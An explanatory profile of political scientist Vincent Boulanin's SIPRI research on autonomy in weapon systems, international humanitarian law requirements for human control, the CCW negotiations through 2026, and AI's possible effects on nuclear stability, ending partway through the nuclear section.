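# Vincent Boulanin on weapon autonomy and AI's effect on nuclear stability

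## Who is Vincent Boulanin, and how autonomous did he find weapons to be?

Vincent Boulanin is a political scientist who studies autonomous weapons and the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). He received his doctorate in October 2014 from the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris, with a dissertation on how the European arms industry expanded into security, according to Science Media Hub's *Vincent Boulanin*. He joined the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) the same year. SIPRI, founded in 1966, is an independent institute that uses open sources to study armaments and disarmament.

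He now directs SIPRI's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. According to SIPRI's *Dr Vincent Boulanin*, he has briefed the UN Security Council and given several presentations to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, and in 2024 he was appointed as an expert to the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. He co-wrote much of his work, including the 2017 study that is the main subject here.

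### The debate he entered

Since 2013, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, though the exact wording is in dispute. The talks draw on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the military gain (proportionality), and take precautions to spare civilians.

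By late 2017, 19 states and a coalition of campaign groups wanted a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. Most other governments said they were still trying to understand the subject. A formal Group of Governmental Experts met for the first time that November, and SIPRI launched *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* for it in the same week. In this report, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) tried to establish what autonomy is, which weapons already have it, and what drives or limits its development. Boulanin was the main author, and Maaike Verbruggen was then a research assistant at SIPRI.

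### Three meanings of one word

Boulanin had done the conceptual groundwork alone a year earlier in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2016), a primer for the same diplomats. He defined autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, through the interaction of its programming with the environment. Experts roughly agree on that much, but beyond it they use the word in three ways, a distinction Boulanin took from the defence analyst Paul Scharre.

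Some people define a weapon's autonomy by the human's role in controlling it. A person is "in the loop" if the machine needs their input at some stage, and "on the loop" if the machine can run by itself while they watch and can step in. People are "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene, which is what most people mean by full autonomy.

Engineers more often use "autonomy" to mean how sophisticated a machine is. On this scale, an automatic machine, such as a factory arm, follows fixed procedures, while automated and autonomous machines can handle some variation in their surroundings. Specialists disagree about where "automated" ends and "autonomous" begins, and nobody has found a good way to measure it.

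The remaining meaning of autonomy refers to the function that is automated, such as navigation or targeting. Boulanin chose this meaning, and he and Verbruggen kept it in 2017. They called autonomy as a general attribute of a system "imprecise, if not meaningless". An aircraft may fly itself but need a person's approval to fire, and these arrangements can change during a mission, so a single label for the whole aircraft hides these differences.

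The choice mattered because governments had based their definitions on different meanings, so two delegations could both condemn autonomous weapons while referring to entirely different ones. The United States defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some weapons already in service meet that definition. The United Kingdom's definition required a machine capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which nobody had built.

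However autonomy is defined, the machinery always has three parts, which sense, decide and act. Sensors collect data and software interprets them, a control system selects an action, and motors, fins or a warhead carry it out. The deciding part varies most. A landmine has a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two values. The Meteor air-to-air missile uses a model of the world, a numerical goal and rules for planning a route to compute the quickest and most energy-efficient approach to a target that someone assigned in advance.

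These two examples support the functional approach better than any of the definitions do, because ranking the two weapons by sophistication would make the wrong one seem more worrying. A human being picks the Meteor's target, but no one picks the victim of the landmine, which is a far cruder machine.

### Can a treaty do without the category?

The 2017 report ends with eight recommendations to the expert group. The first, which follows from this reasoning, is that the group should discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" rather than autonomous weapons as a general category. The next two are that diplomats should focus on how autonomy changes human control instead of on "full" autonomy, and that they should look beyond targeting to swarms (large groups of machines that coordinate among themselves) and intelligence processing.

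An obvious objection is that a treaty has to define what it covers. A state cannot ban or restrict "autonomy in weapon systems", because that would include a warship's autopilot. A government that wants no treaty could also avoid one by discussing functions for another decade.

The functional approach can still give a treaty something to regulate, and the authors' own list of definitions already included a good example. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls a weapon autonomous if it has autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select targets (search for, detect, identify, track) and attack them without human intervention. This definition is based on function and is precise enough for a lawyer to use. It excludes autopilots but covers weapons descended from the landmine.

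The approach still leaves two difficulties. The Red Cross wording covers many weapons that armed forces have used for decades and that few people want to ban, so negotiators who adopt it must still say which uses are acceptable. The words "without human intervention" also bring back the question of the loop, which the approach had seemed to set aside, because it is unclear whether a person who draws a box on a map and launches a weapon into it intervenes in the choice of target. The list of critical functions is open to argument too. In the 2016 primer, Boulanin included battlefield intelligence as well as the use of force, while the Red Cross definition includes only selecting and attacking targets. His advice was sound as a way of running a discussion, but a legal text based on it needs the Red Cross's narrower list, or something like it.

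### What the dataset counted

Boulanin and Verbruggen built a dataset to find out what was already in use. By April 2017 it held 381 military systems with at least one autonomous function, deployed or under development in twelve large arms-producing countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, France, Italy, Japan, Israel, South Korea, Germany, India, Sweden and China. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and 11 were systems they could not classify either way. They included unarmed robots because someone might arm them later.

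They found autonomy most often in movement. About 277 systems could steer themselves in some way, though most of those with "autonomous navigation" followed a series of coordinates that an operator had entered.

The authors openly acknowledged the weaknesses of their data. They worked from company websites, press releases, trade guides, newspapers, interviews and YouTube videos. They looked for three independent sources on each system, often had trouble finding them, and colour-coded each entry by reliability. This method could not capture secret programmes, and sales brochures are not neutral sources on what a product can do. The authors also left out guided munitions such as cruise missiles and torpedoes, which would have needed a separate study, and did not claim to be comprehensive. The figures show that certain capabilities existed, but they are a poor guide to how common those capabilities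 were in the world's arsenals.

In 154 of the systems autonomy supported at least part of the targeting process. That number invites misreading, because it lumps together machines that do very different things:

| Systems | What the software did | Who made the decision to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Helped operators find, track or rank targets | A human operator |
| 31 | The same, mostly in air defence | Unclear: open sources did not settle whether the system could also fire alone |
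| 49 | Could carry the process through to the attack | The system could engage without a person's direct involvement |
| 24 | Found targets and passed the information on | Not applicable: 23 were unarmed, and one had unknown status |

About a third of the "autonomous targeting" systems could demonstrably attack by themselves. As many as 80 systems might be able to, if all the unclear cases can.

### How the software recognises a target

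These systems use automatic target recognition, which dates from the 1970s and in 2017 still worked on its original principle. Engineers store the signatures of certain target types in a library, and the software checks whether incoming sensor data match any of them. A signature may be a tank's shape and height, a missile's speed or radio emissions, or a submarine's sound. If several objects match, fixed rules rank them. The weapon cannot add a new target type after launch.

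All this works tolerably well in good weather against an empty background, but rain or clutter causes more false detections. Existing systems could "distinguish" only in the sense that they ignored whatever was not in the library. They could not tell that a tank crew had surrendered or that a school stood next to the tank, and the law of targeting depends on facts like these. The authors knew of one exception, a now-retired South Korean sentry gun called the SGR-A1, whose software could reportedly detect raised arms.

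Progress in target recognition had been slow mainly because engineers lacked data; sensors had little to do with it. Recognition software needs many examples of each target, in all weather conditions and against all backgrounds. Such collections hardly existed for many targets, especially people, and armed forces often kept the ones they had secret from the engineers who needed them.

### Why most of the self-firing weapons were defensive

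Most of the 49 systems that could attack by themselves protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. They worked this way mainly because people react too slowly. An active protection system, which shoots down anti-tank missiles just before they hit a vehicle, can stop a typical missile fired from 400 metres away if it reacts in 300 milliseconds, but it has to react in about half a millisecond to stop one fired from 10 metres. No crew can approve a shot that quickly, so they can only decide whether to switch the system on.

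The other reason is that the job suits software, which performs best where a programmer can state the task exactly and predict the surroundings. Few military tasks fit that description better than shooting at fast objects in open sky. To identify a target, the computer of the Phalanx, an American naval gun, does little more than check whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits. At least 89 countries had automatic air defences of this type.

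Buyers were more cautious about autonomy in weapons used near people. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, to do everything from detection to firing on its own. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must type a password before the gun can shoot. DODAAM said every customer used that mode.

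Loitering weapons were the only offensive weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen found that could find and attack targets alone. These are expendable armed aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and dive on it. Most flew by remote control, but four operational models, all Israeli, did not need it: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. People set the area, the flying time and the type of target beforehand. The fully autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air-defence radars, which can be detected by their transmissions. Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in the loop when it used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, against targets that included a bus full of Armenian volunteers.

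Britain, Germany and the United States had all started developing similar weapons and then cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems. The US Air Force's reported reluctance to own a weapon it could not control at all times also played a part.

The claim that loitering weapons were the only offensive exception needs correcting, because the authors also describe the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile already in service. It can be assigned an area instead of a particular target and then searches there for armoured vehicles. They say it behaves very much like a loitering weapon, but it was not counted because their dataset excluded guided munitions. The count of four therefore covers only loitering weapons with this ability, and the total number of offensive weapons with it was higher.

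The fifth recommendation, which came from this survey, was that diplomats should argue from cases, asking when and where a given weapon stops being acceptable. The authors suggested loitering weapons as a present-day case and swarms of small drones as a future one.

### What pushed autonomy forward and what held it back

Boulanin and Verbruggen examined the official defence strategies of eleven countries up to March 2017 and found no declared arms race in autonomy. Only the United States had formally put autonomy at the centre of its plans, in its 2015 Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to keep the country ahead of its rivals through new technology. Russian and Chinese experts were watching closely and working on responses.

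Military planners had practical reasons too. Machines react faster than people and do not tire. They can operate where an enemy jams communications, and they can coordinate in numbers no team of operators could handle. Autonomy could also save money. One US Air Force study estimated that letting each pilot control several drones could cut personnel by half or more.

Many obstacles stood in the way of greater autonomy, and testing was perhaps the most stubborn. Each extra thing a machine can sense or do multiplies the situations that testers have to cover, until covering them all is impossible. A machine that keeps learning in service is even harder to test, because everything it learns changes its program and the last test no longer applies. A service in a hurry can deploy a system anyway, as the US Air Force did with the Predator drone, which had failed its operational tests. Soldiers distrusted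 equipment that might fail at the wrong moment, and some saw a threat to their profession. In one survey, a third of the US Air Force pilots who took part would rather have left than fly aircraft by remote control. International law, pressure from campaigners and limited defence budgets were also obstacles.

The authors therefore predicted slow, piecemeal adoption, but said that a drastic change in world security combined with a major war between modern militaries could speed it up substantially.

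### Where the technology comes from

In a companion paper, *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems*, Boulanin (2016) concluded that civilian industry led in inventing the components, with internet companies and carmakers in front. Five of the largest American defence contractors together spent about $4 billion a year on research and development, less than half of what Microsoft or Toyota spent alone. Arms makers still mattered because civilian products rarely suit a battlefield without changes. For example, a warehouse robot works on a mapped floor with no enemies.

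Boulanin recommends that any attempt to monitor or control autonomous weapons focus on development rather than basic research. Basic research in AI and robotics is neither civilian nor military, and the difference appears only late, when engineers adapt a design to a particular user. Controlling research would be difficult and could damage civilian innovation.

This is reasonable for states and large contractors, but it is hard to reconcile with another warning in the same paper, that armed groups could buy robots with advanced autonomous functions off the shelf and fit weapons to them. The "development stage" would then take place in somebody's workshop, and inspectors would have no facility to visit. In that paper, Boulanin proposed talking with industry about keeping such products from terrorists. The last three of the 2017 report's eight recommendations address these concerns. They are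 to learn from civilian industries that already test safety-critical machines, protect civilian innovation from arms control, and look for ways to stop non-state groups from turning civilian technology into weapons.

### Machine learning in weapons since 2017

The fourth recommendation was to demystify machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples of something, such as a tank, and it learns to recognise it from statistical patterns rather than from rules they have written. Boulanin and Verbruggen saw that this could greatly improve target recognition, but that armed forces hesitated because nobody could say with confidence what such a program had learned or how it would respond to something unlike its examples. Researchers had altered a picture of a lion, in ways no human eye could detect, so that the software labelled it a library. In 2017 machine learning in weapons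 was still experimental, and Boulanin and Verbruggen thought its use in deployed systems was unlikely in the near future unless engineers solved the problem of how to test it.

That finding is out of date. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 brought the kind of war they had named as the one thing likely to speed up development. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes this effect. Jamming was a major reason for it. A drone that depends on a radio link is useless once the enemy jams that link, so both sides had a strong motive to let drones complete an attack without an operator, regardless of the state of testing methods.

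In August 2026, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment said in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that Ukrainian forces increasingly use drones that can complete an attack after Russian jamming has cut contact with the operator. The software may also spot targets better than the operator while they are still in contact. Мартищенко's report for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes an enthusiastic description of AI that picks out a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it at all. In October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) gave the growing use of such guidance as a reason jamming might lose its effect, and raised the question of whether decoys could fool it.

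Russia has moved in the same direction. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation, describes Russian drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep guiding themselves after losing contact with the operator. The investigators point out that navigation by camera is old; American Tomahawk missiles had a version of it in the 1980s. The newer systems are cheap and small, need little power and can be moved from one airframe to another.

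These journalists mostly write "AI" and not "machine learning", but image recognition today is nearly always software trained on examples. Software trained beforehand doesn't need to learn in flight, which avoids the worst of the testing problem from 2017. The other half of that problem remains, because it is still hard to predict how the software will respond to a scene unlike its training data, but armed forces at war have decided to accept that uncertainty.

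How close this comes to an autonomous weapon depends, in Boulanin's view, on which functions are automated. If an operator picks a vehicle and the drone flies the last stretch alone, the software carries out the attack but does not select the target. There is good evidence for this use from people who operate the equipment. The evidence for weapons that also select targets is weaker. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, citing Ukrainian intelligence, report that Russian drones and cruise missiles able to search for and choose their own targets have begun to appear. Ukraine is a party to the war and has reasons to stress the danger, so the claim needs more support. If the claim is right, these weapons do what the four Israeli models did in 2017, but without relying on radar signals that reveal the target's position.

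## How much human control does he think the law requires?

No treaty bans a weapon simply because it selects its own targets. Whether an army may use one depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), and Boulanin has written several studies of what IHL requires of the people involved. In the two main ones, he and his co-authors conclude that users must be able to foresee what the weapon will do and limit its effects. They also conclude that the effort this takes depends on the weapon, the place and the operators, and they name no fixed amount of human control.

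### Checking a weapon before anyone uses it

Boulanin began with a legal check that most states neglect. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result.

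Some weapons are unlawful however they are used. A treaty may ban them by name, as with poison and blinding lasers. Others are unlawful because they cause unnecessary suffering, do severe and lasting damage to the environment, or are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. For an autonomous weapon, indiscriminateness is usually the hardest of these to assess, because reviewers need evidence of how the weapon behaves in places where nobody has tried it.

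That evidence is expensive. Boulanin wrote in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015) that reviewers need complex procedures to test performance and assess the risk of losing control. He recommended that states share information and methods to reduce the cost. If software keeps learning in service, both its tests and its legal review become outdated. IMI (2015), a German research group critical of the military, quotes the paper's finding that only 12 to 15 of the protocol's 174 member states were known to have any review mechanism.

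The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017) followed two years later and was more practical. Boulanin and Verbruggen sent governments a questionnaire and described how nine countries organise their reviews, interpret the obligation and carry out the work. A state that has no review process can copy from these descriptions. The nine countries were the United States (which reviews its weapons although it never ratified the protocol), New Zealand, Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland, Sweden and Norway. But the compendium doesn't describe reviews in Russia, China or Israel, and Israel made all four of the self-targeting loitering weapons in the 2017 dataset.

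### Why people must stay in control

A review can judge how much human control a weapon needs only once someone has defined control. Diplomats had been using the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 (named after the treaty provision) promoted. Article 36 (2016) listed the elements of such control as predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credited the phrase's popularity partly to its "constructive ambiguity", and wrote that much work remained to establish what would make control meaningful.

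In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues tried to do some of that work. SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ran the project together, including a two-day expert workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. The conclusions are the four authors' own and do not bind the participants or either institution.

They start from what makes these weapons unusual. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. This causes three legal difficulties:

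- **Numbers.** The weapon matches sensor readings to a stored profile, while the law requires judgements of value. For proportionality, for instance, there is no exchange rate between civilian deaths and military gain.
- **Context.** A house that soldiers are using may be a lawful target, and it stops being one when they leave. Whoever programmed the weapon last week cannot have known.
- **Predictability.** Users can only limit effects they can reasonably foresee. Even simple rules of the form "if x, do y" have different consequences depending on who is standing nearby.

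Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether better technology could remove these difficulties. Some thought that sophisticated weapons might eventually need little human control during an attack, while others held that the law requires people to make the judgements, however good the machine becomes.

The ethical grounds divide in a similar way. If only results matter, the question is whether the weapon puts civilians at more or less risk. Others hold that the decision itself matters, so a person has to intend each use of force and answer for it, and people have a claim not to be killed for matching a profile. Taken strictly, this view would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that shoot down missiles and other uninhabited objects. The authors add that a soldier may show mercy by holding fire when the law would allow a shot, a discretion that a weapon would lack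 even if it were programmed to recognise a white flag.

Armies also want control for their own reasons, because a weapon might hit friendly troops or act against the wider plan. But people are poor supervisors of machines. They trust a reliable system too much and stop checking it, or distrust one that gives false alarms and override it when it is right. They also struggle to take over suddenly after hours of inactivity. After American Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, their commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

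One remedy is more people. Boulanin and his co-authors cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans a team of robots needs:

$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

Here $N_v$ is the number of vehicles, $N_p$ is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people. A swarm of 100 such drones would need 201, although one of the main purposes of building a swarm is to save personnel. The formula comes from research on far smaller teams and may not hold for swarms, but it shows how hard it is to combine careful supervision with that aim.

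### Three kinds of limit

The authors sort the measures into three groups. Users can limit the weapon by restricting its target types, area, flying time and explosive effect, or by making it shut down if it strays. They can control the surroundings, for example by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or fencing off land. Or they can supervise the weapon and keep the power to veto its attacks or switch it off.

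Both camps at the workshop accepted these measures as a minimum, though for different reasons. The authors expect most situations to require all three, with more of one to make up for weakness in another. They doubt that limits on the weapon alone could be enough in most combat, and think supervision is necessary "in all but the most static and predictable" environments. Weapons aimed at people need the most control because a person's legal status can change in a moment, through surrender or injury.

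Supervision must also be real. The authors say that if software proposes a target and an operator approves it without thinking, the system may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Whether the operator thinks before approving is a useful test for any system that nominally has a person in the loop.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. On their reading, the user's duties apply from activation until the weapon stops, including the duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

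In an invented example, a commander sends a loitering weapon against radars. She confines it to a 20-kilometre square of desert for two hours and loads only the signal of one type of military air-defence radar. Such a radar is a military target by its nature and will still be one when the two hours are up. If reconnaissance has established that there are no civilians in the square and none will arrive, she can make the necessary judgements at launch without knowing which radar the weapon will hit, because she knows enough about what will happen when it hits one.

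Now suppose a road crosses the square and families fleeing a nearby town may use it. The radar is still a lawful target, but the commander can no longer settle proportionality in advance, because the harm depends on whether a bus is passing when the weapon dives. She also has a duty to cancel the attack if excessive civilian harm becomes apparent, but she can't do that if she can neither see nor stop the weapon. She could redraw the area to leave out the road, shorten the flight, close the road, or have someone watch who can abort the attack. If the enemy may jam the link, she has to plan for losing the ability to abort. If the remaining limits do not make the effects predictable enough, she is not allowed to launch.

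Jamming pushed both armies in Ukraine towards self-guiding drones, but it also takes away the human supervision that the 2020 report relies on. The problem is smaller when an operator has already chosen a particular tank, since a person has at least judged that target. It is much larger when the drone searches for its own target.

The authors were too reassuring about the weapons of their time. They wrote that all existing autonomous weapons operated under direct human supervision, but in the previous paragraph they had called landmines one of the oldest forms of autonomous weapon and said they were impossible to supervise. They also said only that "most" loitering weapons were meant to have a supervisor, and Boulanin and Verbruggen had described the exceptions in 2017.

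### Who must do what, and when

The next study, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), dealt only with the law. It drew on a year of research and a series of online expert discussions. Boulanin wrote it with Laura Bruun, a colleague at SIPRI, and Netta Goussac, an international lawyer who had also worked on the 2020 report.

They conclude that existing law imposes three conditions. Users must be able to foresee whether the weapon's effects would break the law, and to operate it in a way that respects distinction, proportionality and precautions. It must also be possible to trace what happened back to the people responsible. They write that a weapon would "most likely" be unlawful to use if nobody can sufficiently foresee its effects, and say without that qualifier that it would be unlawful if nobody can limit its effects as required.

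The authors find that IHL gives no general answer to how people and machines should share the work of meeting these conditions. Much depends on how one interprets IHL. If it regulates only effects, an army may use any mix of humans and machines so long as the results are lawful. If it also requires people to evaluate and decide, some tasks can never go to a machine, even one that performs them better.

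The authors do not pick a side. They set out four groups of questions for governments to answer:

| Dimension | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|
| Who | Does responsibility for using the weapon lie with one person or several, and how do their contributions combine? |
| What | May a machine make some or all of the value judgements that the law requires? |
| When | How long before the strike may people make their legal assessments, and how long may the weapon then run? |
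| Where | How large an area may it cover, and in what kinds of surroundings? |

The second row differs from the previous report. In 2020, Boulanin and his co-authors wrote that proportionality "requires uniquely human judgement". A year later, he and a partly different group left open whether a machine could make such judgements. The Red Cross was a partner only in the first study, which may explain the difference, but neither text shows which position Boulanin prefers. Both times, he and his co-authors made the narrower claim that users need reasonable foresight and real influence over the weapon, and cannot get either from its designers alone.

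### Who answers when it goes wrong

The condition about tracing matters because the law assigns blame in two ways, and autonomy complicates each differently. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Somebody has to show that a violation occurred, but generally not that an official meant to break the law. If a drone destroys an ambulance, investigators need to know what the drone's sensors detected, what its operators had set it to attack and what they knew about the area. The accused state usually holds the records that would show this.

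Convicting a person is harder. For the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor generally has to prove that the accused did it intentionally, and courts and scholars dispute whether knowingly taking an unjustified risk is enough. A commander who launched a weapon at tanks and hit a school bus may not have intended to attack civilians. The fault may lie in training data, a skipped test, an outdated map or all of them, each the work of someone who saw only part of the process, so everyone involved could have been slightly careless without anyone having committed a crime.

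States in the CCW expert group agreed in 2019 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", but that principle does not settle which person is responsible. The practical remedy implied by the 2021 report is to settle beforehand who makes which decisions, specify what each person is expected to know and do, and ensure that investigators can reconstruct events. Boulanin expanded on this in a 2022 report with Bruun and Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law. He and Bo then wrote for the ICRC's law blog about the report's lessons for regulation.

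### New rules or existing law?

Those who think existing law suffices have a reasonable case. All states in the expert group accept that IHL already applies to every weapon. It forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks whether a person or a program picks the target. A ban written today might also block weapons that would one day harm fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, and a broad ban would prohibit the naval guns that protect ships from missiles. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman took this position in a 2013 paper subtitled *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*.

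Enforcement is a serious weakness of relying on states to keep weapons lawful through their own reviews, because so few states were known to conduct them. Article 36 (2013) argued for combining national reviews with an international duty to keep weapons under human control. States would need the reviews to put the duty into effect, and the duty would give the reviews a common standard.

The best argument for a ban concerns weapons that target people. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, told CCW delegates in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force against humans reduces them to objects. That argument does not depend on accuracy, so no improvement in the technology can answer it. It won't persuade people who judge weapons only by their results, but the 2020 report gives them a legal reason to worry. It says that weapons aimed at people would probably always need a supervisor,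 or even a person directly choosing the targets, in which case the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

Many governments now favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Boulanin's joint reports fit this approach well. Weapons with unforeseeable effects would fall in the first tier, and the limits on targets, time, area and supervision would make up the second. The 2020 report suggests that new rules would work best as limits on specific types of weapon and on how people use them. But both it and the 2021 report state that they do not prejudge what policy states should choose, so neither endorses the two-tier approach. Bruun alone wrote the SIPRI paper that develops the idea, *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024).

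The evidence in his reports makes a stronger case for new rules than their neutral tone suggests. If governments can read the same law as either permitting or forbidding machines to make life-and-death judgements, telling them to obey it will not settle whether machines may make those judgements.

### The talks in Geneva

Boulanin has contributed to the CCW talks mostly by supplying material. SIPRI launched his 2015 paper at the UN in Geneva, and in April 2018 he moderated a discussion there on weapon reviews, according to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018). He also wrote a 2016 paper mapping the debate and co-wrote the account of the negotiations in the *SIPRI Yearbook 2019* with Ian Davis and Verbruggen.

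The talks have moved slowly, partly because the CCW works by consensus. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked progress towards binding rules at the December 2021 review conference. The expert group later received the more modest task of formulating "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether it would be binding.

Foresight and traceability, two of the 2021 report's conditions, were still disputed early in 2026. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, some participants in a discussion of the draft complained that agreed language on predictability and traceability was missing from it. One delegation wanted to prohibit both unpredictable weapons and weapons that do not allow meaningful human control.

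The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (UN, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), while campaigners accused leading countries of stalling. Support for going further had grown quickly. In September 2025, the main campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots (2025), counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By August 2026, it counted more than 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

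In November the CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and states agreed to keep talking until 2028. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement does not settle whether future measures will be binding. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure and renewed its call for binding rules.

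The willing states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia did not join that treaty and probably would not join this one.

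## How does he think AI could change the risk of nuclear war?

The Geneva talks cover only conventional weapons. In 2018 Boulanin turned to AI's effect on nuclear weapons and on the governments that own them. He and his co-authors concluded that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war in several ways, mostly by frightening governments or misleading them in a crisis, but was unlikely to start a war by itself.

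Their argument rests on two ideas from nuclear strategy. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Strategic stability means that nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to build up their arsenals. Second-strike capability supports stability because if both sides are sure that enough of their weapons would survive an attack, neither gains by attacking and neither has to launch in a hurry. A government that doubts its second-strike capability has a reason to build more weapons, or to fire the ones it has before it loses them.

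### Workshops on three continents

SIPRI used money from the Carnegie Corporation to hold workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo in 2018 and 2019, and another in New York that brought the regions together. Three volumes of essays followed. Boulanin edited the first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), which had fourteen contributors from Europe, Russia and the United States. Lora Saalman edited the East Asian volume and Petr Topychkanov the South Asian one. The three editors and two colleagues then drew the work together in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020).

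The evidence comes from open sources and expert judgement. Governments had published very little about AI in their nuclear forces, and the authors call their forecasts informed speculation. They left out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. The result is a good catalogue of what could go wrong, but it doesn't support estimates of how likely each outcome is.

Boulanin also wrote a primer on AI for the first volume, and the 2020 report's overview of the technology largely follows it. AI appears there as a loose label for many software techniques, more like electricity than a missile because engineers can add it to almost anything. The contributors to the 2019 volume worried less about superintelligent machines than about armed forces overlooking how unpredictably machine learning can fail.

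### Sixty years of automation

The United States and the Soviet Union began automating parts of their nuclear forces in the 1960s. Both wanted to be able to launch on warning, before incoming missiles landed. That required computers that could spot an attack within minutes, but the computers they used made mistakes.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov and his team checked other intelligence and could not tell whether the alarm was real, but Petrov correctly reported it as false. He knew the system's faults, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

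Boulanin and colleagues conclude that people must stay between the warning system and the weapons. But Petrov's reasoning worked only because the false attack was small. In November 1979, American command posts saw a massive Soviet strike after a training simulation got into the live warning display. By Petrov's reasoning, that attack would have looked real. The officers on duty checked the raw data from satellites and radars, found no missiles, and cancelled the alert. Because independent sensors exposed the error, Boulanin and colleagues recommend those too.

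Neither superpower wanted machines to make launch decisions, with one partial exception. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership. The system would act only if someone had switched it on, a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil, and the link to the General Staff's war room was dead. It would then start the process of launching a retaliatory strike by passing authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Perimetr was only semi-automated, since there were still people in the bunker. It may even have had a calming purpose, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow has less reason to fire early on a doubtful warning. The Americans never built an equivalent because they feared a malfunction.

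### Fear of a rival's software

AI could strengthen a state's ability to launch a second strike. Better sensors could give leaders an earlier and clearer warning, and better software could protect command systems from cyberattack. AI could also help inspectors check compliance with treaties. Boulanin and his co-authors expected such gains to be most stabilising between states that were already evenly matched.

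The same technology could threaten another country's second strike. In the most discussed example, large numbers of cheap autonomous vessels might one day search the oceans for submarines that carry nuclear missiles, which are the hardest launchers to find. Naval specialists doubted this would work, because seawater muffles and distorts the signals that sensors need. A more realistic use is to watch the narrow passages that submarines must go through to reach their patrol areas. This would worry China, France, India and Britain most, since each has only a few such submarines.

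A weapon can cause alarm even if it doesn't work or exist. Satellites can count missile silos, but an outsider can't see whether a rival's radar uses machine learning or how good its software is. A nervous government may assume the worst. Boulanin and colleagues list five things it might then do.

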